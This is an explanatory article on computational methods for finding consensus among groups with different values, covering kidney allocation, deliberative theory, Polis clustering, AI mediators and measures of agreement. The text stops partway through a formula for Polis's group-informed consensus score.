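# Computational methods for finding consensus among groups with different values

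## What it means to look for agreement between groups with different values

Computational consensus-finding uses software to work out what people can jointly accept when they disagree about what matters. Some programs count and sort votes, while others draft a common text or search for a deal that every side would prefer to no deal. The field draws on voting theory, political theory about public discussion, and the mathematics of bargaining. Since 2022 it has also made heavy use of AI systems that read and write ordinary language.

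The allocation of donated kidneys in the United States is a typical problem. Patients far outnumber kidneys, and all of them live under the same rule, whether or not they agree with it. The United Network for Organ Sharing, the nonprofit that runs the system, began rewriting the rule in 2003. According to *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), an account from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, a 2008 proposal would have maximised the years of life that recipients gained, which in practice put younger patients first. One patient with polycystic kidney disease objected that favouring the young punished good habits, because years of careful living had kept the patient's own kidneys working and would now lead to a lower place on the list. A later proposal matched kidneys to recipients by age, and the government argued that it broke the Age Discrimination Act. After what OptumHealth Education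 counts as ten years of debate, a rule took effect in 2014 that sent the best fifth of kidneys to the healthiest fifth of recipients.

*Patient preferences, knowledge and beliefs about kidney allocation* reports interviews with British kidney patients. One man said he would probably choose a 20-year-old for a kidney over a 90-year-old, who had already had a life. A woman on the waiting list wanted equal chances for all: "just because you're older, you still want to live". Neither had made a medical mistake, so better medical knowledge would not have ended their disagreement.

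### Facts, preferences and values

Factual beliefs are about what is true or what a policy will do, and values are about what matters. A preference is a ranking of the options, and it usually follows from both. In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) separated beliefs, values and preferences in a dispute over the Bloomfield Track, a road through protected rainforest in the far north of Australia, and found three camps.

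| Camp | What matters most | What the road does | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatists | The local community | Helps the community | Keep it open |
| Preservationists | The environment | Harms the environment | Close it |
| Optimists | The environment, though the community matters too | Helps the environment, for example if tourism spreads concern for the forest | Keep it open |

A vote would count the Optimists with the Pragmatists because both want the road open, although the Optimists' values are closer to the Preservationists'. If a careful study showed that the road was damaging the forest, the Optimists would have a reason to change sides, because they already put the environment first. The Pragmatists could accept all the findings and still want the road open. Information settles a dispute between people who would make the same choice if they held the same beliefs about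 the facts, but it may not change anyone else's position.

The boundary is less clear than the table suggests, since people also disagree about what counts as evidence. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe residents who report illness from toxic pollution while epidemiological studies do not confirm it. Part of that disagreement is factual, and part is about how much proof to demand before acting, which looks more like a question of values.

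The kidney system has since tried to separate the two. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports how the national transplant network prepared a new points score for patients. The network used clinical data for considerations that the data could put on a common scale, such as how blood type affects the chance of a transplant, and asked people about the rest. In the exercise, 431 participants compared pairs of patient profiles and marked how much more one should count than the other, from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extremely important). They strongly favoured a patient with no remaining access to dialysis over one who was an excellent match for a long-lasting kidney, but were split between a child and an adult who had once donated an organ.

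Computing has made the factual part of this work much faster. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* cut the time needed to simulate a year of allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds, so that a committee could compare thousands of policies. A simulation can estimate who would wait longer under each policy, but people still have to decide how much the waiting matters. In the public comments in OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025), one attendee complained that the new score closely resembled the life-years model the community had rejected years before.

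### Counting, discussing and trading

People who still disagree after the facts are in can reach a decision by aggregation, by deliberation or by bargaining.

Aggregation combines people's existing views by a rule. It assumes that those views are settled enough to be worth counting, that the right options are included, and that someone has decided how much weight each vote gets. The choice of weights can change the result. Hospital professionals made up 65% of the participants in the kidney exercise and patients 10%, so, as Larkin points out, the unweighted totals leaned towards the professionals' views. Larkin therefore also gave a version in which six categories of participant had equal weight. In that version, some four members of the general public, about 1% of participants, together counted for as much as roughly 280 hospital professionals. Choosing between these weightings is a value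 judgment that calculation cannot settle.

Deliberation is discussion in which people give reasons, hear others and may revise their views before deciding. It assumes that reasons move people more than status or fluency does. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described the conditions for this as an "ideal speech situation", in which, among other things, everyone has an equal opportunity to speak and be heard. Real discussions fall well short of this ideal. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a European project on access for migrants, elderly people and people with intellectual disabilities, which found that 92% to 96% of the sentences in a set of European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying. The political theorist Iris Marion Young objected that formal argument is a style that suits well-educated men, and that appeals to a common good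 can push aside the concerns of weaker groups.

Deliberation can still change minds, and it need not move people toward the middle. Dryzek and Niemeyer report on a citizens' jury of twelve that considered the Bloomfield Track. At first, no more than four jurors preferred any one of the five options. By the end, seven wanted the road closed, the most extreme option on one side, and five did not. This shows that such a shift can happen, but one small jury is little evidence of how often it does. In a later paper, *The Ends of Deliberation* (2007), Niemeyer and Dryzek argue that researchers can trace changes of preference back to the underlying values and judgments, which would at least show what kind of persuasion had taken place.

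In bargaining, the parties keep their values and trade concessions. This assumes that each side cares less about some points than others, and so has something to give, and that each has an idea of its fallback point, which is what it gets if there is no agreement. Dryzek and Niemeyer give the example of environmentalists who sign up to "responsible development", without coming to like it, because they expect irresponsible development otherwise. A side with a comfortable fallback point can hold out for more, so bargains tend to reflect power. The philosopher John Rawls distrusted them for this reason, because a settlement is likely to collapse when the balance of power shifts.

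Most real processes mix the three. A jury talks and then votes, and negotiators often spend the first day arguing about facts.

### The vote table and other basics

Much of the computation starts from a table of votes, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Each cell holds "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Some cells are empty because few people in a large exercise see every statement. The table below is a small invented example.

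| | The best kidneys should go to those who will live longest | Waiting time should count most | The rule should be public and in plain language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | agree | disagree | agree |
| Ben | agree | disagree | agree |
| Chloe | disagree | agree | agree |
| Dev | disagree | agree | (not seen) |

The columns show that the first and second statements each have two people in favor and two against, while the third has three in favor and none against. The rows show a pattern that is not visible in the column totals. Ana and Ben vote alike, as do Chloe and Dev, and only the third statement has support in both pairs.

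Votes like these record which statements a person approves of. A ranking adds the person's order of preference but leaves out which options they accept, since someone can rank an option first and still find it unacceptable. A voting rule turns approvals or rankings into a group choice, and two reasonable rules can produce different results from the same ballots. Suppose nine people rank three options from best to worst. Four rank them A, B, C, three rank them C, B, A, and two rank them B, C, A. If only first places count, A wins with four. But five of the nine prefer B to A, and six prefer B to C, so a rule based on head-to-head comparisons picks B, the option with the fewest first places.

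A language model is an AI system that learns from a huge body of text to predict the next word, and can then write, summarise and predict responses. GPT-3, a model from 2020, was trained on about 500 billion words. Sharoff cautions that such a model has no direct access to the intentions behind what people write, which matters when it is used to restate their opinions.

A reward model predicts how much a given person would like a given text. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain how such a model can use a participant's written opinion to predict how that participant would rank a batch of draft statements. A computer can then use the predicted rankings to hold a mock election among dozens of drafts and show people only the winner. A system that does this is acting as a mediator, a person or machine that takes in each participant's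 views and proposes a text or deal to all of them, while a facilitator takes part in a live discussion to help it along.

### From Delphi to language models

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), Dalkey and Helmer wrote that its purpose was to obtain the most reliable consensus possible from a group of experts. Each expert answers a questionnaire, the organisers send back a summary without names, and the experts answer again. In *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968), Dalkey found that in most cases the spread of answers narrowed from round to round. This could happen because experts learn from one another or because they tire of standing out, and researchers cannot tell which from the narrowing alone. They can eventually check the predictions and estimates in RAND's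 experiments against events, but they cannot check answers to questions of values this way.

Habermas tied agreement to legitimacy rather than accuracy. In his view, a law is legitimate only if all citizens could agree to it in a properly constituted discussion. Elster (2012), in *Introduction*, first published in 1998, credits Habermas's influence for the rise of the idea that democracy should transform preferences rather than simply add them up. Elster also notes that making decisions through public discussion is as old as Athens, as is the suspicion that such discussion is mostly sophistry.

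The American political scientist James Fishkin put the idea into practice with the deliberative poll. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give participants balanced information, have them discuss the issue in small groups and with competing experts, and then survey them again. According to Democracy Journal, the poll was meant to tell parliaments what the public really thinks, not to replace them. In a 2011 Japanese deliberative poll, support for privatising pensions fell from 69% to 29%. Comparing the two surveys cannot separate the effect of the discussion from that of the information, and the poll does not change the views of people who did not take part.

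In the 2010s, online platforms such as Polis and Remesh allowed many more people to take part. Participants submit short statements and vote on one another's, and software then groups people by their votes. Tessler and colleagues note as a weakness that the platforms rely mainly on the votes and make limited use of what people wrote.

Language models can work with the wording of statements. In 2022 Bakker and colleagues built a mediator that drafted statements for groups, and tested different ways of choosing among the drafts. One method weighted everyone's predicted approval equally, while another was based only on that of the most dissatisfied person. The mediator's successor, the Habermas Machine of 2024, is the best-known system of this kind. Governments have mostly adopted AI for simpler tasks. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026)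 covers 50 uses in 22 countries, and the most common are analysing large volumes of comments, answering citizens' questions and translating.

### Fishkin's trilemma

Fishkin also described the problem that draws many people to automation. A democratic process should include as many people as possible, give everyone an equal voice, and have them think the issue through. Fishkin's trilemma is that familiar institutions can achieve any two of these goals only at the expense of the third. A national vote has mass participation and equality, but most voters have little reason to study an issue when one ballot in millions will hardly affect the outcome. An open online forum may have participation and discussion, but people with time and organisational backing dominate it. A deliberative poll has equality and discussion but leaves out nearly everybody.

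Part of the problem is that each person gets less time to speak as a meeting grows. In a one-hour meeting, twelve people can each speak for five minutes, but 1,200 people would have only three seconds each. Splitting the 1,200 into groups of twelve restores the speaking time, but then someone has to run a hundred groups and combine what they say.

The trilemma reflects cost and habit, and Fishkin does not regard it as unavoidable. He and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a "Deliberation Day", a national holiday on which the state would pay citizens to discuss public issues in local groups. Critics called the plan utopian because of the expense. Automation could lower such costs. The Habermas Machine drafted statements in seconds, while human mediators took several minutes.

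Automation reduces the mediator's work, but *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion moves on, so human attention remains the limit. Automation may also put people off. Sharoff cites a survey of 1,850 people in Germany who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, although they were judging the idea and had not seen any AI output. If reluctant groups stay away, automation could reduce both participation and equality.

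### The steps of the work

Few projects go through every step below, and some let an AI agent stand in for a participant who lacks the time.

1. The organisers decide what will count as consensus.
2. They collect opinions and look for opinion groups, meaning sets of participants who vote alike.
3. Participants discuss the issue, with or without a facilitator.
4. Software ranks the existing statements by their support across the groups.
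5. If no existing statement will do, a mediator drafts new ones.
6. A voting rule picks among the drafts, preferably one that protects minorities.
7. If no statement satisfies everyone, the parties bargain.
8. Researchers or organisers test whether the agreement is real, for instance by asking whether people still endorse the text later and take it to mean the same thing.
9. Someone announces what the group has agreed on, and others decide how much authority to give that announcement.

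## Choosing what will count as consensus

Suppose a town of 100 residents is deciding whether to close its main street to cars. The residents have voted on several statements, and the council wants to announce what they agree on. Before counting the votes, the council has to decide what kind of agreement to look for. Residents might want the same plan for the same reasons or for different ones. They might dislike a plan but accept it. Or they might still disagree about the plan but come to understand what the dispute is about. Political theorists have defended all of these as worthwhile kinds of agreement, and they require different evidence.

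### The same outcome for different reasons

Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, argued that free societies will always contain conflicting religions and philosophies, and that only an oppressive state could get everyone to accept a single one. But citizens might still reach shared principles for their political institutions from different starting points. In his model case, a religious believer supports the basic liberties because their faith teaches toleration, and a follower of Kant or Mill supports them because of a general moral theory. A third person has no wider theory and thinks the political values are normally reason enough by themselves to support the liberties.

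All three have moral reasons for their support, which distinguishes an overlapping consensus from a *modus vivendi*, a bargain that depends on the balance of power and that Rawls distrusted. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century both believed that a ruler should uphold the true faith and suppress heresy, so any toleration between them would end once one side was strong enough. Rawls's test is whether a group would keep supporting the principles if it became dominant. This is hard to check with a vote. Organisers could ask people whether they would still accept a rule if their own side had the numbers to change it, but people can say yes without having to act on it.

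Rawls looked for abstractions shared by people who differ on particulars. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, described the opposite case, in which people who will never agree on principles agree about what to do. He called this an incompletely theorised agreement. For example, some people want to protect endangered species out of duty to nature, others to keep ecosystems stable, and others because an obscure plant may contain a medicine. The seven members of the United States Sentencing Commission could not agree whether punishment should follow what offenders deserve or what deters crime, so they based their guidelines mainly on average past sentences. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes the general method, which is to move to something more particular when people disagree on an abstraction.

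Sunstein argues that this saves time for people with many cases to decide, and that the losing side loses only the decision, because nobody has rejected its deepest beliefs. But people can agree on something bad. The commission may have carried old prejudices into the new guidelines along with the averages.

People can also agree on a vague principle but disagree about every case, as Sunstein notes of those who favour racial equality but split over affirmative action. The evidence so far suggests that software searching for popular statements is not especially likely to pick vague ones, even though a vague statement could collect votes from people who read it differently. In data from the voting platform Polis, *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found no positive association between how ambiguous a statement was and how well it drew support from both opinion groups.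 Among statements written for groups that began divided, highly ambiguous ones failed to win over opponents and also made supporters less enthusiastic.

When people only need to agree on a single, concrete action, it is usually enough that they agree for different reasons. The town can close the street on Saturdays even if one resident wants cleaner air and another wants café tables. But if circumstances change, for example because most cars become electric, the resident who wanted cleaner air may no longer see a reason for the closure, and the agreement provides no basis for deciding what to do next.

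### The same outcome for the same reasons

Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, sets out a stricter standard, which underlies the idea that all citizens could agree to a legitimate law. Everyone affected by a norm must be able to accept, jointly and without coercion, the foreseeable consequences for each person's interests and values if everybody followed it. Participants therefore have to examine the norm from everyone else's position as well as their own. Habermas doubts that anyone can do this alone by imagination in a society with many ways of life. People must also agree for reasons that convince them the norm is right. Habermas distinguishes this from a contract, which each person signs because the terms benefit them.

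This standard concerns what everyone could accept after a fair discussion. A vote records only what people did accept, so no count of votes can establish that the standard is met. Habermas made a similar objection to Rawls, arguing that even if citizens accept a theory of justice and live peacefully under it, this does not show that the theory deserves to be accepted. Besides counting votes, the designer of a consensus system can arrange a discussion that comes closer to Habermas's conditions or ask people for their reasons.

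Shared reasons matter most where a rule has to last and officials will apply it to cases that nobody foresaw. If the town's rule exempts "essential vehicles", someone will have to decide whether a wedding car counts, and that is much easier if residents agree on what the exemption is for. Rawls makes the related claim that agreement on principles of justice is worthless without further agreement on how to weigh evidence when applying them. Habermas admits that although knowing a norm is right gives people a reason to follow it, they may still act on other motives.

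### Nobody objects

Many organisations require less than either. Under a rule of consent, a proposal passes if nobody blocks it. States that disagree about who owns Antarctica have governed it this way for more than sixty years.

van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026), in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, modelled what such a decision reveals about its members. Each member can support a proposal, stand aside or veto it. Suppose, using the values from one of their diagrams, that taking any public stance costs 0.5, that a veto costs a further 0.25, and that a member gains 0.5 whenever the group manages to pass something.

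- A member that values the proposal at 0.3 likes it, but not enough to pay 0.5 to say so, and stands aside.
- A member that values it at −1 would avoid a loss of 1 by vetoing but would give up 1.25 in all, so it stands aside too.
- A member that values it at −2 would come out 0.75 ahead by vetoing. It stands aside only if a veto would cost it at least that much in future cooperation.

The minutes would look the same in all three cases, but they can still set limits on what happened. Suppose ten decisions passed, and documents show that someone stood aside in two of them and that every member actively supported the proposal in another three. Then someone stood aside in between 20% and 70% of the decisions. Documents often show less than this because members have reasons to keep quiet. Van Elteren and Kleshnina cite research by Novak, who found that European ministers sometimes keep their opposition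 off the record to escape blame at home.

Consent also gives great weight to whoever is least willing to let a proposal pass, regardless of how many others object. This probably favours existing arrangements. In a sample of 366 working papers submitted to the Antarctic Treaty meetings since 1991, 80% of the proposals to revise an existing arrangement led to an adopted measure at the same meeting, compared with 38% of proposals for something new. In 2025, for example, the members adopted a revised plan for one emperor penguin colony while still disagreeing about special protection for the species. Part of the gap may be because revisions propose smaller changes, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the veto.

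Consent makes sense when a decision is easy to reverse and depends on everyone's goodwill, and when people can object safely. The last condition is the main concern, because a shopkeeper who rents from the council may stand aside on a traffic plan for fear of upsetting their landlord.

### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

Dryzek and Niemeyer propose that people can keep their different values, beliefs and preferences and still have a meta-consensus, a shared understanding of which considerations matter and how they bear on the options. They distinguish three forms. In a normative meta-consensus, people accept that the other side's values are legitimate. In an epistemic meta-consensus, people accept that disputed beliefs are credible enough to take into account. In a preference meta-consensus, people agree on what the options are and how they relate to one another.

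In the town, a shopkeeper might grant that quiet streets are worth having, a cyclist might grant that shops could lose trade, and both might regard a trial closure as a serious option, yet they could still vote on opposite sides. Such agreement can also prevent voting cycles, in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Majority votes between pairs of options cannot produce a cycle if everyone places the options on the same scale, from fully open to fully closed, and likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite.

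Because a meta-consensus does not choose a plan, it suits a group that has some other way of deciding, such as a vote, and wants the losing side to see the decision as a fair answer to a question both sides recognise.

### Four tests on one set of votes

Most consensus software uses approvals, so its designers have to turn "agreement" into a number. Suppose all 100 residents marked every statement as acceptable or not, and software sorted the residents into two opinion groups by their votes. The 70 people in group A mostly want the street closed, while the 30 in group B mostly do not.

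| Statement | Group A (70) | Group B (30) | Total | Lowest group rate | Product of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: Close the street to cars every day | 67 (96%) | 3 (10%) | 70 | 10% | 0.10 |
| S2: Try a weekend closure for six months, then vote again | 49 (70%) | 20 (67%) | 69 | 67% | 0.47 |
| S3: Close the street to cars every weekend | 63 (90%) | 12 (40%) | 75 | 40% | 0.36 |
| S4: Build a new car park before closing anything | 28 (40%) | 27 (90%) | 55 | 40% | 0.36 |

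Under **unanimity**, no statement passes. Requiring unanimity reflects the view that nobody should have to live under a rule they reject, but it also leaves the street open to cars, which many residents reject. It also requires deciding who counts as a member and which answer is final. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) scored the same 100 human discussion groups in several ways. It found full consensus in 24% of groups using the dataset's running record of each member's solution, in 52% using the answers people submitted (available for 98 groups), and in 57% when ignoring members who had never posted a message.

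**A supermajority.** With a threshold of 75%, only S3 passes. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) suggests the same threshold for citizens' assemblies that would accept or refuse data collection on the public's behalf. The assemblies would pass on only the recommendations that reached it. A threshold counts all residents equally, whichever group they belong to. At 70% the town would also adopt S1, which only three people in group B can accept, and at 76% it would adopt nothing. Nothing in the votes is a reason to prefer one of these thresholds to another.

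**The lowest approval rate in any group.** This test scores a statement by its approval rate in the group that likes it least, much as Rawls's theory of justice gives priority to the worst-off. S2 wins with 67%, although its total approval is lower than S1's or S3's. The test ignores group size and total approval. S3 and S4 tie at 40%, although 20 more people approve of S3. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) extends the test to shortlists by giving each list the score of its highest-scoring statement. Any list that includes S2 would score 67%, and a list of the other three would score 40%.

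A small group can have a large effect on this test. Suppose the software splits five people off from group B. None of them approves of S1, S2 or S3, but two approve of S4. The lowest rate for S2 falls to zero, and S4 wins with a lowest rate of 40%, although only 55 residents approve of it and nobody has changed a vote. One remedy is to let a group's blocking power grow with its size, which is the idea behind the proportional veto core in voting theory.

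**The product of the groups' rates** is the chance that a person drawn at random from group A and another drawn from group B would both approve. For S2 this is 0.70 × 0.67, or 0.47, the highest of the four. Polis uses this kind of score. Like the lowest rate, it ignores group size, but it lets strong support in one group make up for weaker support in the other. A statement with rates of 90% and 50% scores 0.45, while one with 66% in both groups scores 0.44. Ranking by the lowest rate would reverse their order.

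*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* compares the product with a score that adds to it the chance that both people decline. This score is high when groups give the same answer, even if that answer is no. A statement that 90% of each group rejects would score 0.82, compared with 0.57 for S2. That may be useful to a council that wants to know what to drop, but a high score doesn't show that people would endorse a statement.

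Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, offer a formula that covers several of these positions. A statement's score is a weighted average of the groups' approval rates, and each group has the weight

e^(α(b − a)) × s^β

where a is the group's approval rate, b is the lowest rate in any group, and s is the group's share of the population. Raising α gives more influence to the least satisfied group, and raising β gives more to large groups. With α at 0 and β at 1, the score is simply the total approval rate, and S3 wins. As α becomes very large, the score approaches the lowest group rate, and S2 wins. If β stays at 1, S3 is still narrowly ahead when α is 1, by 69.3% to 69.0%, but S2 leads by 69% to 63% when α is 2. Choosing α is a value judgment, like choosing the weights in the kidney exercise: it decides how much a dissatisfied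 minority matters. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds, about AI systems that serve people with different views, that in high-stakes settings predictive accuracy alone may not justify such a choice.

Konya and colleagues used the lowest-rate test in three trials with the US public, each with at least 1,500 people and lasting about two weeks. Participants helped write guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. Overall support for the final guidelines ranged from 75% to 81%, and was at least 70% in every group the researchers checked. Even the vaccine guidelines had support from 72% of Republicans and 87% of Democrats.

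These figures are high for divisive subjects, but the groups were demographic, defined by age, gender, religion, race, education and party, and people may disagree along other lines. Suppose the town's men and women are spread evenly across groups A and B. S3 would then have about 75% support among men and among women, and would look like common ground, although 60% of group B did not accept it. Konya and colleagues note that their method would also work with groups identified from people's votes.

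### Agreement by degrees

A tradition in decision science, often called "soft consensus", treats agreement as a matter of degree. *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Experts rate the options against a list of criteria, using "fuzzy" scores that allow for imprecision. Software measures how far apart the experts are and converts those distances into a consensus index. If the index is below a chosen threshold, the experts get feedback and revise their ratings, and the software recalculates the index. The software ranks the options only after the index reaches the threshold.

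Koundouri, Papayiannis and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus group decision making under model uncertainty*, give a general version in which opinions can be anything with a definable distance between them. A mediator proposes the Fréchet barycentre, which is the point with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to everyone's opinions. That smallest sum measures how divided the group is. The definition is useful when an ordinary average makes no sense. For example, a tram line and a car park have no meaningful average, but a mediator can still look for the available plan closest to what everyone wants.

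For plain numbers, the barycentre is the ordinary mean. Suppose three councillors want to close the street for zero, two and seven days a week. With equal weights, the proposal is three days and the spread is 8.7. After some discussion, they want two, three and four days. The proposal is still three days, but the spread has fallen to 0.67. A simple index of agreement is 1 minus the average difference between pairs, expressed as a share of the seven days. It has risen from 0.33 to 0.81, which counts as consensus if the threshold is 0.8 but not if it is 0.85.

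Graded measures detect shifts in opinion that a yes-or-no vote would miss, but they also assume that the middle is a reasonable outcome. Closing the street on three days might annoy drivers without giving cafés enough reason to buy outdoor tables, so the barycentre would be a plan that nobody much wants. And because the procedure repeats until opinions are close together, anyone who will not move becomes an obstacle, whether that person is stubborn or right. Koundouri and colleagues have in mind settings such as climate negotiations, where nobody can force the parties to comply and all of them feel that they must agree. The method is less useful where some people would rather have no deal.

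### The Deliberative Reason Index

These numbers all measure whether people want the same thing, so they cannot detect a meta-consensus. The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) is meant to measure whether people's preferences differ in proportion to their reasons. Participants rate about 20 to 40 statements of values, beliefs and arguments, called considerations, and rank a smaller number of policies (Flechtner 2026, *The Deliberative Deficit*). They normally do this before and after a discussion.

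For every pair of people, the calculation then takes the correlation between their ratings of the considerations and the correlation between their rankings of the policies. A correlation of 1 means that the two people chose the same order, and −1 means that they chose opposite orders. The larger the gap between the two correlations, the less the pair's reasons match their preferences.

DRI = 1 − (2 / number of pairs) × (sum of the absolute gaps)

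Here are invented figures for three residents of the town.

| Pair | Likeness of considerations | Likeness of preferences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines and Omar | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ines and Ruth | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Omar and Ruth | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The gaps add up to 0.6. Two-thirds of that is 0.4, so the DRI is 1 minus 0.4, or 0.6. Ines and Omar account for most of the shortfall. They see the issue in much the same way but rank the plans rather differently, so perhaps one of them has not thought through what a plan would do. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) describes the same idea as a graph. Each pair of people is a point, with one axis showing how similar their considerations are and the other how similar their preferences are. The score rises as the points move closer to the line where the two are equal.

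The index stays between −1 and 1, the range Flechtner gives, only when the average gap is 1 or less. If two people order all the considerations identically but rank the policies in exactly opposite ways, their gap is 2 and their score is −3.

Two residents who disagree about everything can score a perfect 1 on the DRI, provided that they disagree about the plans as much as they do about the considerations. If two people rank the plans identically but the likeness of their considerations is only 0.2, the gap is 0.8 and their DRI is −0.6. Yet their agreement could be a model overlapping consensus, or one of Sunstein's agreements on endangered species. A low score may therefore mean muddled thinking, or it may mean that people reached the same conclusion for different reasons, and an organiser would have to ask them which it was.

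According to Flechtner, researchers have validated the index on nineteen deliberations the size of a citizens' assembly, and it reliably rose during the successful ones. Discussions among AI agents have produced only small gains. The result also depends on which considerations the researchers include in the questionnaire. If parking for disabled drivers decides how some residents vote, and the questionnaire leaves it out, their preferences will look less consistent with their reasons than they are.

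### Mouffe's objection

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe objects to consensus as an aim. She argues that politics involves conflicts that no exchange of reasons can resolve, and that any consensus is provisional, always excludes somebody, and reflects who had the power to set its terms. Calling it the reasonable position makes the exclusion worse, in her view, because those who still object then look unreasonable. She would prefer institutions that turn enemies into adversaries, who fight hard over the outcome but accept each other's right to fight. She warns that conflict with no legitimate outlet returns in more hostile forms.

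The town's votes partly support this objection. If the council announces that 75% of residents agree on weekend closures, readers won't learn that 18 of the 30 people in group B did not agree. Delivery drivers and shoppers from nearby villages never had a vote. Whoever wrote the four statements also didn't include the option of keeping the street as it is.

Defenders of deliberation reply that agreement and lasting difference can coexist. *Deliberación, pluralism y consenso* answers Mouffe and Ernesto Laclau, another critic, by arguing that consensus is possible within plurality and that researchers can demonstrate it empirically. Dryzek and Niemeyer accept pluralism in values, beliefs and preferences, and seek only meta-consensus, which is agreement at the level above these. A council aiming for meta-consensus would have to report what the two groups still disagree about, because their shared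 understanding includes those disagreements. The adversaries Mouffe describes, who recognise each other's right to fight, arguably already have a normative meta-consensus.

The reply deals better with hidden conflict than with exclusion. Dryzek and Niemeyer themselves say that one must look closely at what a meta-consensus contains and how people reached it. Residents could perfectly understand all thirty considerations on a council officer's list even if the officer had left out the risk that a car-free street would raise rents for people living above the shops.

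## Collecting opinions and finding the opinion groups

In the town example, the council wrote all four statements and 100 residents voted on them. Most projects need to reach more people, and many let participants write their own statements. The agreement a project reports can depend on how the organisers recruit people and how software sorts them into opinion groups.

### Who takes part

An open invitation lets in anyone who hears of the exercise and cares enough to join. It is cheap and can draw thousands of people, but they select themselves. vTaiwan, a Taiwanese consultation process, recruits this way. According to Participedia, a public database of participation projects, it probably misses people with less education or money, and Bertelsmann Stiftung notes that it favours people who are at ease with technology.

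Suppose a larger town has the same mix of views as the example, but supporters of closing the street make up 90% of those who respond instead of 70%. Total approval for closing it every day (S1) would rise from 70% to 87%, while approval within the two groups would stay at 96% and 10%. Lopsided turnout therefore distorts group-based scores less than totals, provided that the opponents who respond think like those who don't. If very few opponents respond, the software may not detect them as a group.

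Organisers can make the group of participants more balanced with a quota sample, in which a survey company recruits people until they match the population on chosen traits. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the country by age, gender, income and geography. They could not match for race because they depended on the survey company's demographic data. They also screened out people who had never read or talked about generative AI, after a pilot without this filter produced poor data. Their results therefore describe Americans who already knew something about the technology, and people new to it may have wanted different rules.

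A stratified lottery comes closest to supporting a claim about the public. Organisers send invitations at random and then draw the participants from those who accept, in proportions that match the population. As with an opinion poll, the reasoning is that a perfectly random sample can stand for everyone, within a margin of error. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) call this the microcosm hypothesis in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*. For 1,000 people, the margin is about three percentage points either way. But many people decline, and those who accept are probably unusual in ways that no quota covers. If they also deliberate, their final views may differ from those of the public, which has not had the same discussion.

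Some projects combine a small assembly with large, open online conversations. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) describes Austria's 2022 climate assembly, which met over six weekends while more than 5,000 people took part in five online conversations that fed into it. The online conversations can turn up ideas that a small assembly would miss, and the assembly can then examine them.

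### From votes to a map of opinion

Those online conversations ran on Polis, open-source software that dates from 2012. An organiser describes the subject and supplies some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time, vote agree, disagree or pass, and can add a statement of up to 140 characters. They cannot reply to one another, which makes it harder to drag the conversation off topic but also prevents them from asking what a statement means.

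Gelauff analysed 119 Polis conversations with detailed voting records. The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements. The organiser had typically written 23 of those statements before the conversation opened. People cast about 32 votes each. Moderators also have a large influence. They rejected about 45% of all the statements participants submitted, although the share was lower in the typical conversation.

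According to Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) in *Polis*, the software records an agreement as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. If someone has not seen a statement, it fills the gap with the average vote of those who have. In the kidney table in the first section, Polis would enter +1 for Dev's missing vote on the plain-language rule, because the other three people agreed with it. Polis drops anyone with fewer than seven votes because there is too little information to place them.

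With 100 statements, each person is a row of 100 numbers. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, reduces these to two. The first is the combination of statements on which people differ most, and the second is the combination that captures most of the remaining variation. For the kidney table, the first combination is the vote on "longest life" minus the vote on "waiting time", which places Ana and Ben at one end and Chloe and Dev at the other. The statement about plain language has no effect because everyone has the same value for it. Since the map shows only disagreements, two groups can be far apart on it and still agree on many statements.

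The filled-in averages pull people who voted on few statements towards the centre. To correct for this, Polis divides the total number of statements by the number each person voted on, then multiplies that person's distance from the centre by the square root of the result. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre as before.

Polis then uses k-means to find groups on the map. This method places a chosen number of centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the groups settle. Polis tries two to five groups and rates each result by how close people are to others in their group and how far they are from other groups. A new number of groups must rate best four times in a row before Polis adopts it, so that the display doesn't change every few votes.

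The software describes a group by finding representative statements, which the group's members are much more likely to agree with than other participants are. In the town, S1 has an estimated approval rate of 0.94 in group A and 0.13 in group B, a ratio of about 7.6, so it represents group A well. Polis also considers how many votes support the difference.

For common ground, Polis uses the product of the groups' approval rates, which it calls group-informed consensus. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a page from the nonprofit behind Polis, gives the estimate for each group as

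(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

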